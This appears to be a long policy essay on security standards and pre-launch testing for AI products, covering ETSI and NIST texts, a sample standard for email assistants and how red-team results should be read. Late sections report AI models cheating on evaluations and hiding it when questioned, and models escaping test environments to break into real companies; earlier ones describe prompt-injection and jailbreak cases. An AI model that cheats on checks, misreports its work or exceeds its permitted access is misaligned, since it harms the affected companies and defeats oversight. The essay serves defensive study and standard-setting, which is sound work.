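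Some buyers respond by holding back. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. This is roughly what Akerlof's model predicts when buyers can't tell good products from bad, and careful companies lose sales along with careless ones.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because the owner of a bad car knows that it is bad, while the maker of an AI product may not know how easily an attacker could exploit it. Finding out costs money and the answer may be unwelcome, so a company that can't profit from being secure also has less reason to look for flaws.

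### Makers do not bear all the losses

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security also tends to fail when the people who could prevent an attack are not the ones who suffer from it. In one of the paper's examples, American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal or prove the customer wrong. In Britain the customer usually bore the loss, so banks had less reason to be careful, and fraud spread.

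Anderson also explained why software companies rush to release products. A program often becomes more valuable as more people use it, partly because other companies then build products that work with it. The first company to attract many users may keep them for years, so it can be rational to ship a product now and get it right by the third version. This effect may be weaker for chatbots, since a user can try a competitor's in a minute. It grows stronger once an assistant stores memories about a user and connects to their email and calendar.

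The losses from AI products often fall on people who never chose them. Women could appear in Grok's images without being xAI customers, and Services Australia had to repair a portal that an OpenAI agent had broken into. A company also loses something when its product fails, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, but nobody knows how large its share of the losses is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclosed to their investors. It could not observe what the incidents cost, so when a company had not disclosed a risk, the incident might have cost it nothing or the company might have left the cost out.

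Insurers could pass some of the losses back to careless companies by charging them higher premiums, but so far they mostly don't. Trout and colleagues say that most of this risk falls unnoticed under ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A company can launch a product too early even if it calculates its own costs and benefits correctly. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a firm $40 million and reduce the chance of a $500 million harm by 20 percentage points. The delay would reduce the expected harm by 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million, so it would be worthwhile counting everyone's losses. But if the firm would bear only a fifth of the harm, its own expected saving would be $20 million, which is less than the delay would cost it, so it launches without waiting.

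This leaves out the users, who go without the product for two months. If they lose benefits worth B beyond what they would have paid, a delay is worthwhile overall only when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the firm's cost plus B. In the example, B must be below $60 million, which is $6 per user over the two months for a product with 10 million users. People would pay that for an assistant that saves them an hour a week, though perhaps not for a button that edits pictures on a social network.

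The table shows variations on the example, with amounts in millions of dollars. In each one, the firm bears a fifth of the harm and loses $40 million from the delay.

| Case | Expected harm prevented | Firm's share | Benefits users lose | Firm's choice | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 20 | 0 | Launch | Delay |
| Users lose a little | 100 | 20 | 30 | Launch | Delay |
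| Users lose a lot | 100 | 20 | 80 | Launch | Launch |
| Delay cuts the risk by only 5 points | 25 | 5 | 0 | Launch | Launch |
| Harm of $1.5 billion | 300 | 60 | 30 | Delay | Delay |

The firm's choice does not depend on the users' column, so when it launches and that is also best for everyone, the match is partly luck. Making the firm bear more of the harm would bring its choice closer to the one that is best for everyone. In the original example, it would delay once its share rose above 40 percent. But a firm that bore all the harm would delay even if users lost $80 million in benefits as a result, because those benefits don't appear in its accounts either.

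The GPT-4o update resembles the case in which a delay cuts the risk by only 5 points, because more of the same testing would have achieved little. A delay could cut the risk from Recall by far more, because Microsoft could fix much of the problem by changing the design.

If customers go to a competitor during the delay, the competitor gains much of the $40 million the firm loses, and users lose less from the delay. The delay then looks better overall, unless the competitor's product is less secure. This is also why a firm may refuse to wait alone but accept a rule that makes all its competitors wait too.

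### The argument for learning in public

AI companies also defend early release by arguing that they can't make a product safe without watching people use it. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It promised to release new systems cautiously and gradually, with safeguards, and to improve them as it learned. It repeated the point after the GPT-4o rollback, writing that for subtle problems "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". On this view, a company that keeps a product in the laboratory for an extra year will still be surprised at launch, and by then the product will be more powerful and the surprise more dangerous. A series of small releases also gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt.

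The GPT-4o update supports part of this argument, since two days of public use revealed what OpenAI's launch tests had missed. But the release was hardly gradual. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replaced the model within two days and did not announce the change in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. People who came to ChatGPT in distress that weekend were not told that they were helping to test a new model.

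The main objection to releasing a product in order to learn from its use is that the company gets the knowledge and the sales while the users bear the risk. In a medical trial, volunteers hear about the risks and agree to them, and an independent committee can stop the trial. Users of an AI product may accept terms of service, but the people in their photographs and the recipients of their emails are not asked to agree to anything.

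A company can often learn nearly as much from a smaller release. If a flaw affects one user in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. On average, three people in such a trial would run into the flaw, compared with about 5,000 in a release to 500 million. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a phase before launch in which volunteers try a model and give feedback. But even a large trial can miss a flaw if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial users had already tried the flattering model, but the company was measuring whether they liked it, and they did.

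Some flaws do appear only in real use. People use products in ways nobody planned for. OpenAI said it had not fully recognized how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months, so a test lasting a few weeks can't show them. A laboratory also can't reproduce every combination of apps, files and saved memories on people's own accounts, or a trend like the one in which Grok's users requested bikini pictures after Musk posted one. For these flaws, the sensible course is a limited release to people who know what they are trying, with monitoring and a quick way to undo it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but a leaked inbox or a published set of weights can't be taken back. The argument for finding flaws through public release is therefore much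 weaker for products that can cause irreversible harm.

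## What a security standard for launch would contain

A launch standard for AI products has to define which products it covers and which attackers they must withstand. It has to list the required controls and tests, and state which test results count as a pass. It also has to specify the evidence a company must keep and its duties after launch. The main European, British and American texts contain some of these parts, but none sets a numerical threshold that a product must meet.

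### The parts of a standard

The standard's scope determines which products must meet it, and when. It must include limited previews, like Bing's, and any way of reaching a model that carries its own risks, like Grok's public account. Gekker and colleagues want standards to cover the whole system, including hardware, ordinary software and suppliers, because attackers can bypass a strong defense in one part by attacking another. For example, DeepSeek left a database open to the public, a security failure unrelated to how its model behaved.

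A standard also has to specify which attackers a product must withstand, since no product can withstand them all. Companies can hire testers to imitate most criminals, but according to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. Before it goes on sale, an email assistant needs to withstand a stranger who can send its user any number of emails, but not a foreign intelligence service that breaks into its maker's offices.

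Controls are features the product must have, such as a lock on the sending tool. Tests check whether the controls and the model work. Each test needs a stated amount of effort, because a tester who stops after an hour may miss vulnerabilities. KIOS's *Certification and Evaluation*, a list of standards from a research center in Cyprus, summarizes a document on this problem from ETSI, a European standards organization. Under that document, a product passes a test if the tester detects no vulnerability, and separate criteria can determine when the tester may stop.

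A pass threshold lets the test result determine whether a product can launch. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but no rule made those doubts a reason to stop the launch. A company's evidence should also identify the exact version it tested, so that an assessor can later confirm that customers received the same one. OpenAI and a former employee disagreed about this point when the company tested intermediate versions of its models.

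Duties after launch cover the flaws that the tests miss. The Grok data leak still worked 77 days after Adversa AI reported it. A repair deadline would have made that delay a violation, and a withdrawal rule would have required xAI to switch off the affected function until it fixed the leak.

### The ETSI baseline and the UK code

The most complete official text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It grew out of the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025 for use in developing a global standard. The two share 13 principles and much of their wording. ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract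 requires them to.

The principles cover a product from design to disposal. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Companies must train their staff in AI security, keep an inventory of their systems and data, assess the risks of outside components, and record where public training data came from. They must also log what the system and its users do, publish a policy for people who report vulnerabilities, and prepare for incidents. When an AI system, such as an agent, interacts with other systems, its permissions on them must be "only provided as required for functionality". For example, an assistant that only summarizes email would not be given a tool for sending it.

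It is much harder to establish that a product has failed. The main provision on testing requires developers to ensure that whatever they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". A product could succumb to every attack in testing and still meet this requirement. Another provision requires developers and operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Every current assistant would probably fail this provision if it were read literally, but any product with a few safeguards would pass a generous reading. The text gives no success rate or number of attempts for deciding whether a product passes. Operators may also choose their controls partly by "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can comply with weaker controls.

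The wording is also weak in places where the cases in earlier sections suggest it matters. Four of the six provisions on testing are only recommendations, including the one on using independent testers. Repeating security tests after a major update is recommended but not required. Developers must supply patches "where possible", with no deadline.

A company can still fail parts of the ETSI text, because an auditor can check whether it published a reporting policy or kept logs. But these checks test how the company is organized more than how its assistant handles a hostile email.

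ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system meets the baseline. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a separate method for automated and continuous assessment, arguing that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous assessment could help with products like Bing, which Microsoft was changing every day, but it doesn't supply the missing thresholds.

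### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written several documents on AI security, all of them voluntary. In July 2024 it published SP 800-218A, which adds tasks for generative AI to its general guidance on secure software development. The tasks include protecting training data and evaluating models. They don't cover how a company deploys and operates the finished system, and NIST offers them as a basis for planning, not as a checklist. A company could complete every task and still sell an assistant that follows instructions an attacker has planted in an email.

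A second text, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still a draft. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defense. The preliminary draft appeared on December 16, 2025, and drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, but the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The name changed because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The finished profile will help organizations manage their risks, but it will not be a test that products pass or fail.

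NIST's newest work concerns agents. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that deploy them may use it too. It therefore covers the stage at which an OpenAI model broke into the Medicare portal. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the recommended controls include the fewest possible permissions, a strict list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit any mistakes in these controls.

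The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The Medicare breach fits this definition, but the resignation letter in OpenAI's browser test does not, because an attacker's email had told the agent to send it. A company that followed only these practices would therefore need other guidance for prompt injection.

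NIST is preparing some of that guidance. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until December 18. The draft classifies attackers by their goals, abilities and knowledge, which would help standard-setters define which attackers a product must withstand. NIST also plans to update its guide to handling security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

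### Thresholds in companies' own frameworks

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that come closer to pass or fail rules, although they deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Ideally, once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, such a framework requires safeguards of a stated strength, and the company pauses development or release until they are in place.

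*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it defined thresholds with words like "severe" and gave no measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause. The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly.

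Vague promises become a problem once a law relies on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. They also found a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. More exact commitments are therefore possible, since at least one company has already made each of them.

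### The July 2026 agenda

*AI Security Priorities*, the agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, is the work of twelve authors from the testing company Irregular, the research organization RAND and several other institutions. To choose their priorities, they first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. The authors combined the results in a formula:

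cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If two groups are already working on a project, the formula divides its value by three, on the assumption that a newcomer would contribute a third of the total.

AI security standards had the eighth-highest score for cost-effectiveness. The agenda lists them seventh because it puts one higher-scoring project, protocols for auditing AI companies, only on its list of the most important projects. Standards narrowly missed that list. The researchers converted the five possible ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. On this scale, standards averaged 32.5 for importance, and the project in tenth place averaged 35.2. With at most 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have added at least 6.4 points and lifted standards into the top ten. The exact ranks therefore mean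 little, but it is informative that experts rated standards near the top of 68 projects for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

The agenda's advice on writing a standard is more useful than the ranking. Gekker and colleagues want measurable requirements and a clear statement of which products each one applies to, since teams within one company may otherwise interpret the same text differently. A rule on monitoring should state how quickly the system must detect an attack and how many false alarms are acceptable. The standard should base its threats on real attacks, including those that only governments and large companies see, and should be revised regularly. For red teaming at AI companies, Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines such as two weeks to fix urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by a second test. Agents should receive short-lived permissions for a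 single task instead of all their user's permissions. A second AI agent should not be the main check on the first, because models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes.

Much of the agenda concerns the theft of model weights by foreign states, so not all of it applies to consumer products. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations and that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. One author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave the disclosures to independent reviewers and told them to look for bias. These interests are a reason to be skeptical that red-teaming specifications deserve second place on the cost-effectiveness list, but less of a reason to doubt that requirements should be measurable, since measurable requirements would also expose a bad testing company.

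### A sample standard for an email assistant

The sample standard below applies to any assistant that can read a person's inbox and act on what it finds. It takes effect before anyone outside the company can use the product, even in a preview. It assumes an attacker who knows how the product works and can send the user any number of emails and calendar invitations, but does not have the user's password. It also assumes that some users will try to defraud other people. The figures are illustrative, and a standards body would have to set the actual ones.

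1. Permissions: Every task starts with read-only access to the user's own mail and calendar. Software outside the model unlocks sending, deleting or creating events only when the user allows it for that task. Testers replace the model with a script that attempts every forbidden action, and the software must block them all.

2. Approval before data leaves: The user must see the exact content and recipient, on a screen the model cannot alter, and approve them. This applies to messages, shared calendar events, and any web address or image link that the model writes. Testers try every outgoing route with a script, and none may work without approval.

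3. Attack test: Testers who did not build the product write 100 new scenarios in which an email or invitation contains planted instructions. An automated attacker makes 320 attempts at each, and human experts then spend 200 hours improving the most promising ones. All safeguards stay on. The product fails if any attack gets data out without approval, or if attackers manage to falsify the assistant's answer in more than five scenarios.

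4. Ordinary use: The assistant carries out 1,000 typical requests in test accounts with nobody attacking it. It fails if it changes or deletes something the user did not mention in more than one of them. Users must be able to undo any deletion for 30 days.

5. Misuse: The assistant writes to no more than 50 new recipients per user per day. It must refuse at least 95 of 100 plainly fraudulent requests, including some that use publicly known jailbreaks.

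6. Records and repairs: The company keeps the exact version and all test results, including failures. It answers outside reports within two working days. If a flaw lets data out without approval, the company repairs it or switches off the function within seven days. Before launch, it demonstrates that it can switch off any tool for all users within an hour. It repeats the automated tests after every change and the human tests after major ones.

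The 320 attempts match the number that Kurakin and colleagues allowed their automated attackers. Without defenses outside the model, attacks succeeded against even the strongest model in about a third of the scenarios. A company probably could not pass the attack test through model training alone, but it might if its permission and approval controls worked. The test would then serve mainly to find gaps in those controls, such as an outgoing route that nobody had listed.

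The misuse requirement is the weakest of the six. A letter that gives new bank details in a supplier's name looks the same whether the supplier or a fraudster requests it. The limit on new recipients restricts mass fraud, but it does not protect the victim of a single well-targeted letter.

### Past failures against the sample requirements

The table applies the sample requirements, adapted to each product, to failures described in earlier sections. "Prevented" means the failure would not have happened as it did, although a variation might still have succeeded. "Reduced" means it would have been less likely or less harmful. These are judgments, because nobody can rerun the events.

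| Failure | Kind | Judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini calendar invitation | Exploitable | Prevented | A question about Tuesday's meetings would have started in read-only mode, so Gemini could not have created the event that leaked them. |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Exploitable | Prevented | The attack needed no click from the employee, but an approval screen would have required one before any document left. |
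| Grok's encrypted web page | Exploitable | Prevented | Grok put the user's data into a web address, which the user would have had to approve. |
| The postmark-mcp add-on | Exploitable | Reduced | Testing each update might have revealed the malicious line, but the add-on ran outside the assistant's own controls. |
| DeepSeek's open database | Exploitable | Untouched | The requirements test the assistant and not the company's other servers. |
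| Air Canada's chatbot | Unreliable | Untouched | The chatbot gave a false answer and took no action. |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Unreliable | Untouched | None of the tests measures flattery. |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | Unreliable | Untouched | OpenAI was still training and evaluating the model and never meant to launch it. |
| Grok's image editor | Misusable | Reduced | Plain requests to undress people would have failed the misuse test, but some reworded ones would have got through. |
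| The ten-minute jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute | Misusable | Reduced | The expert used a publicly known weakness, which the misuse test would have included, but new jailbreaks would remain possible. |
| Open-weight models without safeguards | Misusable | Untouched | People who download a model can run it without the software that enforces the requirements. |

Ordinary code would have prevented the three thefts, whether or not the model recognized the attack, but only if users read the approval screen. An employee who expects Copilot to send a document may approve the wrong one, and attackers would start writing emails that make an approval look routine.

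A wider scope would cover some of the remaining cases. Requiring access controls on every server would have covered DeepSeek, and the ETSI baseline already includes a similar requirement. Applying the permission rules to models in training, as the American practices for agents recommend, might have stopped the Medicare breach. But each extension would add work for companies whose products never had the problem. The sample leaves false answers to consumer law and professional rules by design.

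### Prescribing controls or results

The permission and approval requirements tell a company which controls to build, while the attack test sets a result that its product must achieve. Controls are cheap to check because a script can confirm that they are in place, and engineers know in advance what to build. The attack test is more expensive. If expert testers charge $200 an hour, its 200 hours cost $40,000, which is trivial for Google but a lot for a startup with its first assistant.

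Prescribing specific controls fixes one design in place. An approval screen may be the best protection available today, but requiring it may get in the way of something better. Approval screens also become less effective with use. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who constantly have to approve actions they did not initiate will grow tired and start approving everything. Someone whose assistant drafts 40 replies a day is unlikely to check the recipient and content of each. The assistant would still comply with the standard even if its approval screen no longer protected anyone.

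A standard that requires a result lets the company choose the design, and it is closer to what users care about, which is whether their data gets out. But passing means little if the attacks used in the test are weak. In the phishing study by Tan and colleagues, agents that caught every phishing email from public collections still fell for new ones, so a company could pass an old test by training on it. Testers have to keep writing new scenarios, and a product that passed in January might fail the same standard in June. Two teams of testers may also reach different verdicts on the same product.

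Much of the ETSI baseline avoids both difficulties by prescribing a process, such as assessing risks or keeping an inventory. This suits a text that has to cover everything from chatbots to power grids. But a company can follow a required process and still come to the wrong conclusion. xAI, for example, assessed the risk that people would use Grok to make sexual images of others, and rated it low.

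For an email assistant, it makes sense to require specific controls where ordinary code can enforce a limit, and to require test results where safety depends on how the model behaves. The standard could also let a company replace a control if its product passes a harder test without it. For example, an assistant with a design like CaMeL's, which keeps text planted by an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, might be allowed to send routine replies without the user approving each one. It would have to pass the attack test with the approval screen switched off, and would fail if any data reached the attacker.

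## What testing before launch finds and what it misses

Before a pre-release evaluation starts, the company and the testers agree on what the testers may see, which version of the product they will examine and how long they have. The testers then attack the product and report what they find. The company fixes the flaws, and ideally the testers attack the fixed version too.

OpenAI has described in some detail the testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser, run code and read a user's connected files. The testers included two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The testers found serious flaws both before and after OpenAI released the product on July 17, 2025.

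### The tests of ChatGPT Agent

AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would make the product help with biological weapons. A criminal would see only the product's answers, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI also received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could probe the others, and stopped banning the testers' accounts.

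AISI began testing in May with an older model, o3, and an early version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Starting with an older version saves time, but someone then has to check that the findings still apply to the version that launches. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

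The research nonprofit FAR.AI had less time. It tested the biological safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks and found three ways past some of the layers, but none past all of them. OpenAI also hired 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who considered 110 of their results unsafe and flagged another 69 for review. Only 16 of these 179 results exceeded OpenAI's own thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed the problem behind each of those results or decided on review that its policies allowed the content.

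OpenAI had patched all seven of AISI's jailbreaks by launch day but still planned to send the updated system back for further testing, so at least some of the retesting happened after launch. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

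CAISI tested whether an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, but found two new vulnerabilities only when it attacked the released product. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

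If CAISI had stopped when it first saw the flaws, it would have recorded them as harmless. A rule requiring CAISI's approval before launch would have helped only if CAISI had also had time to examine the flaws again. The quick repair is encouraging and suggests that the seven days allowed in the sample standard are realistic for a company expecting reports. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST both confirm the collaboration, but most of the details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting it as a success.

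### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a product n times under random, typical conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers can rule out a failure rate with 95 percent confidence if this chance would be below 5 percent at that rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, (1 − p)ⁿ falls below 0.05 when p is above about 3/n, so testers can rule out failure rates higher than that.

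After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. A product with that rate would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses. Testers would need 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in a million.

Passing a small test does not rule out a high failure rate. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. If those tasks had been a random sample, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI picked the tasks because they were risky, so the rate in everyday use is probably far lower, but the eight passes don't establish that.

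Some reassuring test results rule out only a large effect. OpenAI had people trained in other sciences answer questions about making biological weapons, once with ordinary internet search and once with ChatGPT Agent. With ChatGPT Agent, the average score was higher on one quiz (50.5 percent, against 44.7 with search) and lower on another (36.9 percent, against 37.8). OpenAI reasonably concluded that the product did not have a large effect, but a small one remains possible.

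The choice of test cases matters at least as much as their number. On a set of artificial web pages with planted instructions, the model behind ChatGPT Agent ignored the instructions 99.5 percent of the time. On a harder set, in which the attacker wanted the model to fetch sensitive data and send it out, the model resisted only 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one of OpenAI's older agents. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the weaker result. Neither result accounts for the filters and confirmation steps around the model.

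### Why attackers break the formula

The 3/n formula assumes that the trials resemble actual use. That is reasonable for an assistant's ordinary mistakes but not for attacks. Suppose one in a million possible emails could hijack an assistant. A test with 3,000 random emails would almost certainly find no hijackings, and that result would be quite accurate for random mail. But an attacker who finds an email that works will send that one. The relevant failure rate is then the rate for that email, which might be 50 percent, as in CAISI's attack.

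Testers who reuse old attacks should choose ones that worked on resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had worked on weak models were less likely to carry over to stronger ones. Testing a strong model with those attacks would make it look more secure than it is.

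A better measure than fixed tests may be how long skilled people take to make their first successful attack. AISI's jailbreaks, for example, took 10 minutes and 7 hours. This time approximates the effort an attacker would need, and testers can adapt to the product as an attacker would. The measure also distinguishes between products that all pass the fixed tests.

The same arithmetic applies to hours. If experts find working attacks at a constant average rate, T hours without a success rule out only rates above 3/T per hour. FAR.AI's 40 hours would be consistent with a rate as high as one complete break every 13 hours, and the sample standard's 200 hours with one every 67. At $200 an hour, 67 hours of work costs $13,400, and five people could do it in two days. That is a lot to spend on robbing one person's inbox but little if the same attack works on a million people's inboxes.

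The hours testers take to find a flaw are hard to compare, partly because testers differ in skill. Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning should also need less time than outsiders, so their results should understate how long an outsider would take. A team may also get lucky and find in an hour what usually takes ten. A standard that counted hours would therefore have to specify the testers' tools and access, and use several teams.

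### Thousands of copies of one attack

Automated attackers can produce far more attempts than people can, but those attempts may be less varied than one would expect from their number. In the November 2026 study that Zorz describes, researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods neither had been trained on. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy failed on 11. The sample is small, but the pattern held in three of the study's four setups.

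The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words. Both tools had checks to force variety, but these compared wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters.

A clean test result is weaker evidence when many of the attacks use the same technique. If a company reports that its assistant resisted 3,000 attacks, but these were 30 techniques in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000. Nearly 10 percent of techniques might still work. A standard should therefore count techniques. One system does this by rewarding its attacker for techniques it hasn't found before. Off-the-shelf attacks worked less than half a percent of the time on average against models trained with this system, but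 attackers who kept rewriting their prompt injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 difficult tasks.

### Cheating and recognizing a test

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined exercises that require a model to break into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters. Every model sometimes tried to get the answer by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for a published solution. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives a total of 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs.

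Questioning the models did not reliably reveal the cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often omitted the cheating. AISI reads the transcripts by hand and believes that no cheating has inflated its published results, but evaluators don't always have time for such reading. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

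Most attempts by models to cheat on tests may fail. NIST reports that when CAISI searched its older records in 2025, it found that cheating had produced a correct solution in at least 0.1 to 4.8 percent of runs, depending on the test. The resulting error doesn't always favor the company. Cheating on a test of hacking ability makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while cheating on a test of whether a coding assistant does its job makes a bad product look ready.

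A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting that the situation was artificial in about 13 percent of automated scenarios. A model that suspects a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. This makes improvements hard to interpret. After the training described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 0.4 percent of test cases, down from 13 percent. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to notice evaluations might confound the result.

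Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sealed environment with clues about its surroundings partly removed. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together some of the institute's recent research.

### Break-ins during security tests

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. This contributed to several break-ins in 2026, all during evaluations of how well models could hack. Companies run such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. They give the model a fictional target and switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack, because these would hide how well the model can hack.

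On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model had broken into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

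Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google learned of this at the end of July and made sure the companies knew, but it did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in September. Google saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognized a real company, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

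All three companies were using test environments from Irregular, a security company where several employees co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. The environments should have been closed off from the internet, but they were not. In Anthropic's case, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta's spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

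The missing precautions were ordinary. Anthropic wrote that somebody should have checked every path to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them. The instructions could also have listed which systems were off limits. One supplier served several large developers, so the same kind of mistake led to break-ins at all of them.

Better containment would have prevented the break-ins but not fixed the models. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had changed its mind. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this behavior as biased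 reasoning and recklessness, and says its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

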